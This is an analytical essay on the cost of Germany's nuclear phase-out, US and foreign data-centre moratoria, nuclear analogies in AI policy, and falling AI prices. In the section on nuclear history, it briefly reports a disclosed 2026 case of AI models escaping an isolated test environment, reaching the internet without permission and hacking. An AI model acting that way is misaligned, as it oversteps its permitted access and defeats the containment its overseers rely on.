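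"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the closures cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by burning more fossil fuel. It argues that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to conclude that the closures were worth it.

The estimate fell considerably before publication. The 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year (nearly €11 billion), with over 70% of it due to extra deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 deaths a year, which implies a value of at least $7.6 million for each death. The study's most contestable choices are how to value a death and how many deaths to attribute to a given amount of pollution. But halving the value of a death would still leave a cost of about $8 billion on the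 2019 figures, and no reasonable choice would turn the cost into a benefit.

The starting date for counting the loss is less clear. The estimate measures what Germany lost each year by not running the plants, but the 2011 closures largely restored the schedule in the 2002 phase-out law, so only the first few years of that loss are due to the reaction to Fukushima.

### A Germany that went on building

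*What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) combines the two kinds of counterfactual. The baseline is the *Energiewende*, Germany's shift to renewable energy, from 2002 to 2022. Emblemsvåg estimates that it cost €696 billion, with €387 billion spent on building and running wind and solar plants and €309 billion on subsidies.

One alternative to Germany's Energiewende keeps all the reactors of 2002 running, at a cost of €91 billion over twenty years. The other also builds new reactors. It costs €364 billion, which is €332 billion less than the Energiewende, and leaves electricity from fossil fuels 73% below its actual 2022 level.

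Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes rejected the calculation in *Critical response to the scientific article*. They point out that owners of wind and solar plants use subsidies to pay for those same plants, so adding the subsidies to the spending counts most of the money twice. They give the example of a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of which comes from their parents. Emblemsvåg's method would put the cost of the car at €500 a month.

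The objection is correct, and it removes most of the savings.

| | Cost | Saving as published | Saving without the added subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energiewende | €696 billion, or €387 billion without the added subsidies | – | – |
| Keep the reactors of 2002 | €91 billion | €605 billion | €296 billion |
| Keep them and build new ones | €364 billion | €332 billion | €23 billion |

Dropping all the subsidies may go slightly too far, since most but not all of the spending is double counted. But other errors favour the nuclear case. Wietschel and colleagues say that Emblemsvåg overstated wind investment in 2002 about fourfold. Emblemsvåg's investment figure for that year is $42.6 billion, almost certainly nearly all for wind, so correcting it would more than eliminate the remaining €23 billion.

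Keeping the old reactors would still have saved money, because €91 billion spread over their output is only about €25 per megawatt-hour. The exact saving of €296 billion is less meaningful, because it includes the full price of wind and solar plants that will produce electricity for years after 2022, while most of the old reactors would by then have been near the end of their lives. Germany could also have kept its reactors and built the renewables. Emblemsvåg notes that the two produce almost the same amount of electricity, about 186 and 182 terawatt-hours a year, so growth in wind and solar power roughly offset the nuclear closures instead of replacing coal.

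The case for new reactors is much weaker. Emblemsvåg leaves out financing because the figures for renewables exclude it too. But at a 7% cost of capital, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a reactor built over seven years, and far less to that of a solar farm built in one. Emblemsvåg also assumes that reactors would run at 90% of capacity while supplying three-quarters of Germany's electricity. France's reactors, which supply a similar share, run at 77%. Emblemsvåg accepts that Germany would have needed more trade with its neighbours.

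The building schedule is the least believable part. Emblemsvåg scales it from China's, so the first new reactor opens in 2010, and by 2019 about sixteen are producing another 186 terawatt-hours a year. The cost of each reactor is the average of Barakah's and Olkiluoto 3's, and Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish EPR, took 199 months to build. A German reactor started in 2003 and built at that pace would have opened around the end of 2019, when the model already has all sixteen running.

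## Opposition to data centres, compared with opposition to nuclear plants

We cannot observe how many more reactors would have been built in the 1970s without protests. The campaign against data centres can be measured as it happens, although estimates differ widely. It mostly targets *hyperscale* data centres, very large computing sites that companies use to train and run AI models, among other things. People who fear a repeat of what happened to nuclear power argue that local opposition could stop a useful technology for decades.

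### From town votes to statewide pauses

Most restrictions began as local *moratoria*, temporary freezes on new permits that give officials time to write rules. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, counted 55 active moratoria in April 2026 and 183 by early August. Broader counts, which include limits on noise, water use or distance from houses, passed 500 in August, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*.

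Some places paused data centre development before receiving a specific proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause in August because developers had approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, paused new sites through the end of 2031 because of its limited water supply.

State politicians then took up the idea.

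| State | Date in 2026 | What the measure pauses | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | April | New sites above 20 MW | 18 months, but the governor vetoed it |
| New York | 14 July | Environmental permits for new sites above 50 MW | Up to a year |
| Texas | 3 August | New grid connections, until the state finishes an audit | No fixed end |
| Texas | 21 September | Permits from the state environmental regulator | No fixed end |
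| Oregon | 9 October | Air and water-discharge permits | Until 1 July 2027 |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the moratorium bill after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine still abolished its tax incentives for data centres. New York therefore became the first state with a pause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were then seeking grid connections there. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Some legislators think the order is too weak, and a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New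 York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

In late March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres, as NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports. The bill has very little chance of passing while Donald Trump is president, since he has signed orders to speed up construction.

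The midterm elections of 3 November strengthened the opposition much more. The winning candidates for governor in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause construction statewide, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. About 40% of the country's pending data-centre capacity is planned for states whose newly elected governors made such promises, according to data from the market-intelligence company Cleanview cited in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). Voters had also approved, or were on track to approve, 46 local measures that hold up development, including at least 17 outright bans on large sites.

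Those states have 40% of the capacity, but a pause would stop only part of it, because a governor may exempt projects that already have permits and some pending projects would never be built anyway. It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that data centres were consistently deciding elections.

### What opponents object to

A Gallup survey published in May found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centres near their homes and that 48% strongly oppose them, according to the trading platform Webull. Respondents mentioned electricity and water use, pollution, noise and higher bills. Industrial Info reports that opposition has nearly doubled in a year. The question was about sites near people's homes, so some of the 71% may accept a data centre elsewhere.

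Secrecy has made the dispute worse. Developers often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents sometimes learned about a project late. Towns also doubt the promised benefits, because a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Some opponents dislike AI itself, and the *Financial Times* column *Is AI the new fracking?* lists fear of AI job losses among the reasons projects have stalled.

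The argument about bills is the easiest to test. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, complaining that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Whether she is right depends on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year and has to recover $500 million a year for its power stations and lines, or $50 per megawatt-hour. A 230-megawatt data centre running all year would buy another 2 terawatt-hours. If the grid can supply it without new equipment, the same $500 million is spread over more sales and the charge falls to $42. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on power stations and lines and shares that cost among all customers, the charge rises to $58. Existing customers gain only if the data centre adds less than $100 million a year in costs or pays the difference itself.

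Growth in electricity demand has lowered prices in some cases and raised them in others, depending on how much spare capacity grids had. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that it had tended to reduce average prices across American states in the preceding years, when many grids had capacity to spare. But PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern states, was running short, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one auction to data centres. In these auctions, PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is high, and customers eventually cover the cost.

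Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) attributes the power shortage mostly to older problems. Demand was flat for about twenty years, so utilities got used to building little, while slow permitting and the closure of old plants held back supply. This is a good explanation of why the grid was unprepared, but it doesn't contradict the residents, because one large new customer can be very expensive for everyone else when a grid is already short of power.

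Water is harder to generalise about, because the amount a site uses depends on its cooling system and the harm depends on the local supply.

### Over $100 billion blocked, or three projects delayed

Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by the firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its count for the first quarter of 2026 nearly matched its total for all of 2025 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). The second-quarter figure was about half as high (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

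SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates a far smaller effect. Its analyst Maya Barkin examined individual projects in areas with local moratoria and published an estimate in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the firm raised that estimate in October and expected 38 gigawatts of data centres to open in 2027.

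| Source | Date or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 projects, $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | 1.5 GW delayed, of about 20 GW in areas with local restrictions |
| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Three projects, 2.3 GW delayed, of about 21 GW |

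According to the October estimate, more than 300 local bans delayed 11% of the capacity in the areas they covered, equal to 6% of the capacity due to open in 2027.

The two sources use different units, which makes the gap between them hard to see. CloudBurst, a developer in Texas, plans a 1.2-gigawatt site for more than $10 billion. At that price, $130 billion would pay for up to about 15 gigawatts, though much less if developers include the cost of chips in their totals. The tracker may therefore have counted several times as much capacity in one quarter as SemiAnalysis found delayed by all the local bans combined.

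Much of the gap arises because the sources differ on what counts as a project. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) argues that most cancelled projects existed only as announcements, with no equipment on order, no agreement to connect to the grid and often no financing. In April the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, while the state's record demand was about 85. SemiAnalysis does not consider 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand in that queue real, and it leaves projects it thinks unlikely out of its forecasts.

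Maine shows how much this choice matters. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the state's moratorium bill because Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned. But the ban started at 20 megawatts, so the project in Jay would hardly have needed an exemption unless it was larger than that. SemiAnalysis evidently didn't count it. Leaving it out may be sound forecasting, but people in Jay had a real proposal to argue about.

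The two sources also measure different kinds of obstruction. Barkin counts only delays from formal moratoria, and concludes that most projects in the affected areas were already protected from the moratorium or would not need the frozen permit until it ended. Data Center Watch also counts the effects of rejected rezonings, lawsuits and other local opposition. A developer that gives up one site and builds at another can add to Data Center Watch's total even though national capacity is unchanged.

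Counts of moratoria miss some delayed projects, such as a large campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. To generate power on site, the developers applied for permits for two separate gas-turbine plants, each just under the pollution threshold for stricter review. State officials calculated that both could exceed it. The public sent in about 7,155 comments, and the state ordered a hearing. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. Opponents caused only part of the delay.

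About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due in the twenty leading states in 2027 is already under construction, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, so new restrictions can hardly affect those sites. For the same reason, the number of American reactors kept growing through the 1980s although utilities had placed their last orders in 1978. SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders have not started most of it.

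The October estimate also excludes the Texas permit freeze. Barkin and colleagues call the freeze the biggest risk to their forecast because Texas accounts for almost 30% of the capacity due in 2028. Before the election, they calculated that about 30 gigawatts would be in states with a pro-pause governor if every pro-pause candidate won, and 5.7 gigawatts if the less restrictive candidates won. The results were much closer to the first case. How much of the 30 gigawatts is delayed depends on which permits each project still needs and how long the pauses last.

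SemiAnalysis has the better estimate of what local bans had delayed by October, because it checked individual projects. Its forecast of 38 gigawatts is less certain. The Next Web reports a JPMorgan estimate that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure unless the bank counted many more speculative projects. Both companies behind the counts also have a commercial interest in the subject. Data Center Watch charges for reports on political risk, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies.

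### Nuclear power or fracking?

Opponents of nuclear reactors usually won when buyers were already losing interest. In the United States, orders ended because electricity demand grew more slowly, and the Clamshell Alliance's occupation of Seabrook did not stop that plant. West German protesters delayed the reactor at Wyhl until the region no longer needed it. People who say the anti-nuclear campaign is repeating itself against data centres therefore overestimate how much protest did to end reactor construction.

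Demand for computing capacity remains strong. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) estimates that companies signed nearly $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases in the first nine and a half months of the year. If demand for AI later falls, people will probably credit protesters with data-centre cancellations that would have happened anyway, as they often do with cancelled reactors.

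The *Financial Times* column argues that a better comparison is fracking, in which drillers crack rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas. Opponents had local environmental and health concerns and stalled drilling in some places. New York State banned fracking in 2014, but neighbouring Pennsylvania kept drilling, and American gas production continued to grow. If data centres follow that pattern, bans will affect where companies build much more than how much they build.

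The nuclear comparison is more useful for judging how long a pause on data centres could last. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. The government still had none in 2025, and the ban remained in force. A data-centre pause with a fixed end date is much less risky for developers than one that lasts until officials consider a problem solved.

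The objections also differ in how easily a company can meet them. A data-centre developer can pay for a power line, install quieter fans or use less water, whereas a utility could not promise that a reactor would never melt down. Barkin and colleagues say that some developers now offer households credits on their electricity bills, much as Japan paid towns to host reactors, and that Amazon and Google have begun to drop non-disclosure agreements. These measures would not satisfy people who object to AI itself.

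Brookings, a think tank, opposes using moratoria as a substitute for oversight and wants technology companies to take responsibility for educating the public. The Maryland Tech Council, an industry group, calls residents' fears "misunderstood or vastly overstated". Better information would help in towns where developers kept their plans secret, but not much where residents understand the project and expect to pay for it.

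### Who can say no, and what it costs

An American reactor needed a licence from one federal agency, and opponents could fight it there and in court. A data centre's design needs no federal licence. Opponents can object to zoning boards, county councils, state permitting agencies and grid operators, but a refusal usually covers a small area and is not always final. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. Developers have also started suing over refusals and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Yet opponents often succeed. By August, developers had dropped about 71% of contested proposals in Michigan and 56% in Indiana, according to Heatmap figures reported by The Next Web.

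A statewide pause is much closer to what reactor opponents achieved in West Germany and Japan, where a law or a governor's refusal could affect every plant. By early September, New York and Texas were the only states with full blocks on permits, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, also wants a block, although the state has almost no data centres.

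Data centres have also begun to face rule changes during construction, which did so much damage to American reactors. The Texas audit affects projects already under way and may upset existing contracts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026), and the state will refuse to connect projects that don't comply. Unlike a reactor backfit, though, the order affects whether a data centre can connect and doesn't require the builder to redesign it. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts at a cost of up to $15 billion, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. That is at most about $0.3 billion per gigawatt, less than 4% of the construction cost at CloudBurst's price.

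Data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though it can take more than four years from buying the land to finishing the project. By the interest formula given earlier, a project built over 18 months at a 10% cost of capital ends up costing 7.5% more than its overnight cost. A year's delay during construction raises that to about 13%, while a reactor built over twelve years at the same rate costs 87% more. Interest therefore can't ruin the owner of a delayed data centre as it ruined some nuclear utilities. Delay is still expensive because chips lose value quickly, and a company that has already bought them earns nothing from them until it can turn them on.

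Cancelled data centres and cancelled reactors leave different people with the losses. When utilities abandoned reactors, their customers, shareholders and bondholders shared the bill, sometimes after years in court. Data-centre developers and their lenders take most of the loss on a building. In Texas, a developer that withdraws must also pay the costs its utility has incurred, and gets back only 20% of what is left of its financial security, according to the law firm Foley (2026). The other 80% is used to benefit electricity customers. These rules protect customers better than the American rules for reactors did, although Foley expects the state may allow larger refunds. Customers elsewhere could still pay for a power station that a utility built for a data centre that never opened.

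Losses can also spread through the stock market. Technology shares in the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% two days after the midterms. Stock and Thornton attribute the fall to expectations of tighter regulation.

Developers can move data centres much more easily than utilities could move reactors, because a data centre can train an AI model for users anywhere, while a utility had to serve customers in its own region. Even a short move can avoid a local ban. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules don't apply.

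The need for electricity limits companies' freedom to build elsewhere. They go to Texas because it has land, gas and a grid that was quick to accept new customers, and few other states could absorb the data centres Texas was due to add in 2028. Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. Amazon, for example, is backing a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, with permits for up to 7.65 gigawatts. But such plants need air permits, which Texas froze in September. Each large state that pauses new data centres leaves developers fewer places to build, so seven or eight statewide pauses at once would have a much greater effect than several hundred town bans.

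### How earlier pauses abroad ended

Other governments paused data centres before any American state did. Korolov (2026) notes in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that many jurisdictions worldwide have moratoria. Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland introduced theirs long enough ago to show what can follow, and none has gone back to approving new sites as freely as before.

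Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it had little land and electricity to spare. It lifted the pause in 2022 but limited how much companies could build and made them meet efficiency standards. In 2023 it chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more. Singapore remained a regional hub, but much of the growth went across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, where developers built much larger sites.

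Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres in July 2019 and allowed them again a year later, with limits on location and power use. In February 2022 the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national pause on hyperscale sites, during a dispute over a campus that Meta wanted to build at Zeewolde. Meta dropped the plan. The government then made the restriction permanent, except in two areas in the north of the country where hyperscale sites already existed.

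Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin and expected the pause to last until 2028. Data centres were using about a fifth of the country's electricity. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the pause with a rule that large new sites must provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby, so developers can build near Dublin again if they meet it.

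## Whether cheap and abundant AI depends on early choices

Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland all paused data centres and later let some building resume. Nuclear programmes have rarely restarted so easily. After a long gap in orders, France took seventeen years to build Flamanville 3, and Germany is dismantling plants it might have restarted. People who apply this history to AI often assume that AI would be just as hard to restart, and therefore that a country's decisions now could deprive it of cheap AI for decades.

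### Arguments for AI policy from nuclear history

The most common argument is that over-regulation could stall AI as it stalled reactors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a version of it in *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (a16z, 2024), a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen that Andreessen's firm published. Andreessen blames slow American productivity growth since the 1960s largely on layers of regulation, and says the country could start building 1,000 reactors tomorrow if it chose to. He recommends regulating particular uses of AI and leaving the technology alone. A drug designed with AI, for example, already needs the same approval as any other drug.

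Andreessen compares AI with nuclear power without explaining how AI would follow the same path. A stronger argument would be that many rules, none of which looks fatal alone, each add some cost and delay. Investors then become wary, and nobody campaigns for the lost benefits because voters never see them. The American record partly supports this, since rules that changed during construction made reactors much more expensive. But orders collapsed mainly because growth in electricity demand slowed, and the plan for 1,000 reactors that Andreessen credits to Richard Nixon doesn't appear in Nixon's speeches on the subject.

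AI would fully repeat the history of American nuclear power only if new rules interrupted expensive training runs, made AI uncompetitive with human workers, and scattered the people who know how to build models, so that repealing the rules later would not revive the industry. The argument depends mostly on the last condition, because many industries recover once a government repeals a bad rule.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the same history to argue for more safety work. Its *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that one large AI disaster, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, could turn the public against the technology. The full article, which Just Security published, proposes government testing of advanced models, central reporting of AI incidents, and response plans that companies and the government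 agree on in advance. According to the article, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide.

Much of that 72% probably had other causes, since American orders had collapsed five years before the accident. The article also implies that Germany closed all 17 of its reactors because of Fukushima, although the closures largely followed a law from 2002. Japan is much better evidence for the CNAS argument, because one accident there stopped a whole fleet that was still growing.

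Nuclear power's reputation may also have been unusually vulnerable to accidents. According to a Gizmodo article, few countries want reactors because the public first met nuclear technology as a bomb. If so, the accidents confirmed a fear that people already had. Most people first met modern AI as a chatbot, so one accident might do less harm to its reputation.

According to CNAS, on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking. AI companies kept increasing their spending on computing afterwards, but the incident was too mild to show much about how the public would react to a disaster. It is also a problem for Andreessen's approach, because the models did this during testing, before there was any use to regulate.

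Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed in 2023 that a federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability, as nuclear regulators license reactors. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) opposes a general licence, despite its title. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that AI systems consist of the same kinds of hardware and software as other computer systems, so a licence broad enough to cover them would also cover many other systems and reserve basic tools for a privileged few.

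Khlaaf wants to borrow a different nuclear practice: rigorously checking every component, even the concrete, on the principle that small failures combine into large ones, as when a small software bug led to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Khlaaf also says that AI companies compare future AI with nuclear war while resisting rules on the systems they already sell.

Component checks also add expense, as the American plants showed. Khlaaf would limit the expense by applying the checks only to high-risk uses. Sofia Guerra, who supports nuclear power and later wrote about its regulation with Khlaaf, thinks the expense makes the technology acceptable. In an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, she said nuclear power is safe, but "it's safe because we make it safe".

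Altman has also named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for regulating AI worldwide. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency. President Eisenhower proposed it partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to claim leadership in it. AI companies that ask for regulation may have similarly mixed motives.

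Most academic work comparing AI with nuclear technology concerns weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The cost of building reactors is not one of them. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it provides concepts and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals seem open to discussion.

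That is a fair defence of using nuclear history to generate ideas. Predicting that a pause in AI would last for decades is a stronger claim, and it holds only if AI shares the features that made reactors hard to restart.

### How AI differs from reactors

Manufacturers make far more chips than reactors. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, the publications list of the research group Epoch AI. A chipmaker can correct a fault and make many thousands of the improved chips within months, while EDF had to save its improvements for the next series of reactors.

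Data centres are much larger units, but companies build them quickly and to nearly the same design. Huawei is building almost identical three-storey buildings at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). China's reactors take five to six years.

Savings from repeated building also spread between countries more easily in AI than in nuclear power. American and French reactor builders saved money only when the same firm built the same model again, so a country that stopped building lost its savings. Chip buyers benefit from the chipmaker's experience, and a country that has built no data centers for five years can still buy this year's chips. It would, however, lose practice in constructing the buildings. The finished part of Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion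 for 170 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt including chips. The Texas developer CloudBurst plans a site for a little over $8 billion per gigawatt, which is probably the price without chips. Comparing a Chinese site with a Texan one is rough, but it suggests that local construction makes up only about a fifth of the total cost.

Skills may also be easier to keep in AI than in nuclear power. Electricians who wire data centres can work on factories and hospitals during a pause, whereas welders of reactor vessels have few comparable jobs. AI researchers are a bigger worry, because there are fewer of them and they can move abroad, taking their skills with them.

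AI chips become obsolete within years, whereas France gets most of its electricity from reactors that EDF ordered more than forty years ago. If chips last about five years and a country pauses for that long, its rivals will have to replace nearly every chip they owned when the pause began. Any lead they keep will come from power lines, grid connections, experienced firms and customers, which last longer.

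An asset's life also affects how much the interest rate matters. Suppose one company borrows $1 billion for chips that last five years and another borrows $1 billion for a reactor that runs for sixty. Each repays its loan in equal yearly payments.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment for the chips | Yearly payment for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $218 million | $36 million |
| 10% | $264 million | $100 million |

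The higher rate adds a fifth to the cost of the chips but nearly triples the cost of the reactor. Cheap state finance is therefore much less important for AI than for nuclear power, where every country that kept building reactors for decades had it in some form.

The short life of chips also makes borrowing riskier because the company must earn the money back within a few years. EDF could wait out its surplus of electricity, but an AI company's surplus chips would lose most of their value before the surplus ended. The sums involved are growing fast. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

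Demand for chips currently exceeds supply, so AI has not had the kind of slowdown that ended American reactor orders. If one came, lenders who lost money could demand higher returns for years, as investors in American reactors did. A financial collapse is probably the part of nuclear power's history that AI could most easily repeat, and it could happen without regulation playing any part.

Rule changes during a project do less damage when the project is short. A utility that took twelve years to build a reactor faced several rounds of new rules, and each could require it to tear out finished work. An AI developer that builds a data center in two years faces far fewer, and can often meet a new requirement for a model with more testing or added software. Rules that halt a training run or block a grid connection could still be expensive, because the chips lose value while they sit idle.

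The most important difference is that a country can import AI's output. Electricity crosses borders only where there are power lines, and Japan had none to its neighbours. A hospital in Dublin can use an AI model that runs in Texas, with a delay too short to matter for most purposes. It can also download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the best models of any kind by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

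### How fast AI gets cheaper

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of reactors ever did. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games from 2023 onward. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, for about 30 cents per question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop in price.

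That example is unusually steep because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the decline at 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites estimates from about threefold, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold.

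AI models can score well on benchmarks and still fail to produce finished work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, some of its real tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. If people have to check and redo the output, the cost of a completed job falls more slowly than the cost of an answer. Some companies may also be selling AI below cost, as General Electric and Westinghouse did with their turnkey reactors. If so, the price would overstate how much cheaper the technology has become.

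Even so, AI is clearly getting cheaper, both from the leading companies and through open models. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten those companies less than they seem to, because the companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A country that has built few data centres therefore has two sources of cheap AI, and nobody can withdraw the open models once people have downloaded them.

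### An eight-week delay

These prices give a rough measure of what a pause costs. Suppose a country stops building data centres, and compute there becomes 50% more expensive than elsewhere. Assume that AI prices rise in proportion. A task that costs $100 abroad then costs $150 at home. But prices are falling 13-fold a year everywhere, so the home price soon reaches $100 too. The delay is

delay in years = ln(how many times dearer) / ln(yearly fall in price) = ln 1.5 / ln 13 ≈ 0.16

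or about eight weeks. The same formula gives a much longer delay if prices fall more slowly or the penalty is larger.

| Yearly fall in price | Delay if compute costs 50% more | Delay if compute costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (the slowest estimate above) | 18 weeks | 72 weeks |
| 4.7-fold (for performance first reached two years ago) | 14 weeks | 54 weeks |
| 13-fold (average) | 8 weeks | 33 weeks |
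| 75-fold (for newly reached performance) | 5 weeks | 19 weeks |

China's reactor construction costs have stayed roughly level since the early 2000s. Without a falling price, a country whose reactors cost 50% more would never reach China's price by waiting. High costs are therefore probably more persistent for reactors than for AI.

The eight weeks are only how much later the country reaches a given price. For as long as the penalty lasts, it still pays 50% more than its competitors on any given day. That may hardly matter to a hospital that spends little on AI. But a company that spends as much on compute as Anthropic, close to $40 billion a year at its latest rate, would pay an extra $20 billion annually. It would move its work abroad, and some of its staff would probably follow.

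The example also assumes that the country only wants to use AI. A company that trains the most advanced models has to buy a huge amount of raw compute, and Roodman and Bye find that the price of compute has fallen about one-sixth as fast as the price of AI performance. At that rate, a 50% penalty amounts to a delay of almost a year.

Scale is a further problem, because the best models need more and more compute. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, even a country that started with the largest site would, after a two-year pause in building, have only about one-eleventh the capacity of the new record at its largest site. It would then need about two more years to build a new site and would have to compete for scarce chips.

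So a pause might set a country's users back by weeks or months, while its AI developers might lose their place among the leaders. The second loss would matter more for the United States, which has most of the companies that do frontier training, than for Ireland, which had little of it to lose.

### When other countries control the supply

The delay stays short only if the country can keep buying chips or AI services from others. China can't, and it trails the United States even though it never paused and has plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's vast expansion of power generation as the advantage that could help it narrow the gap.

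So far, power has not made up for China's shortage of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that by the end of 2026 China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States 56. That American lead of a little over two to one covers data centres of every kind, and the lead in AI compute at the largest sites is much wider.

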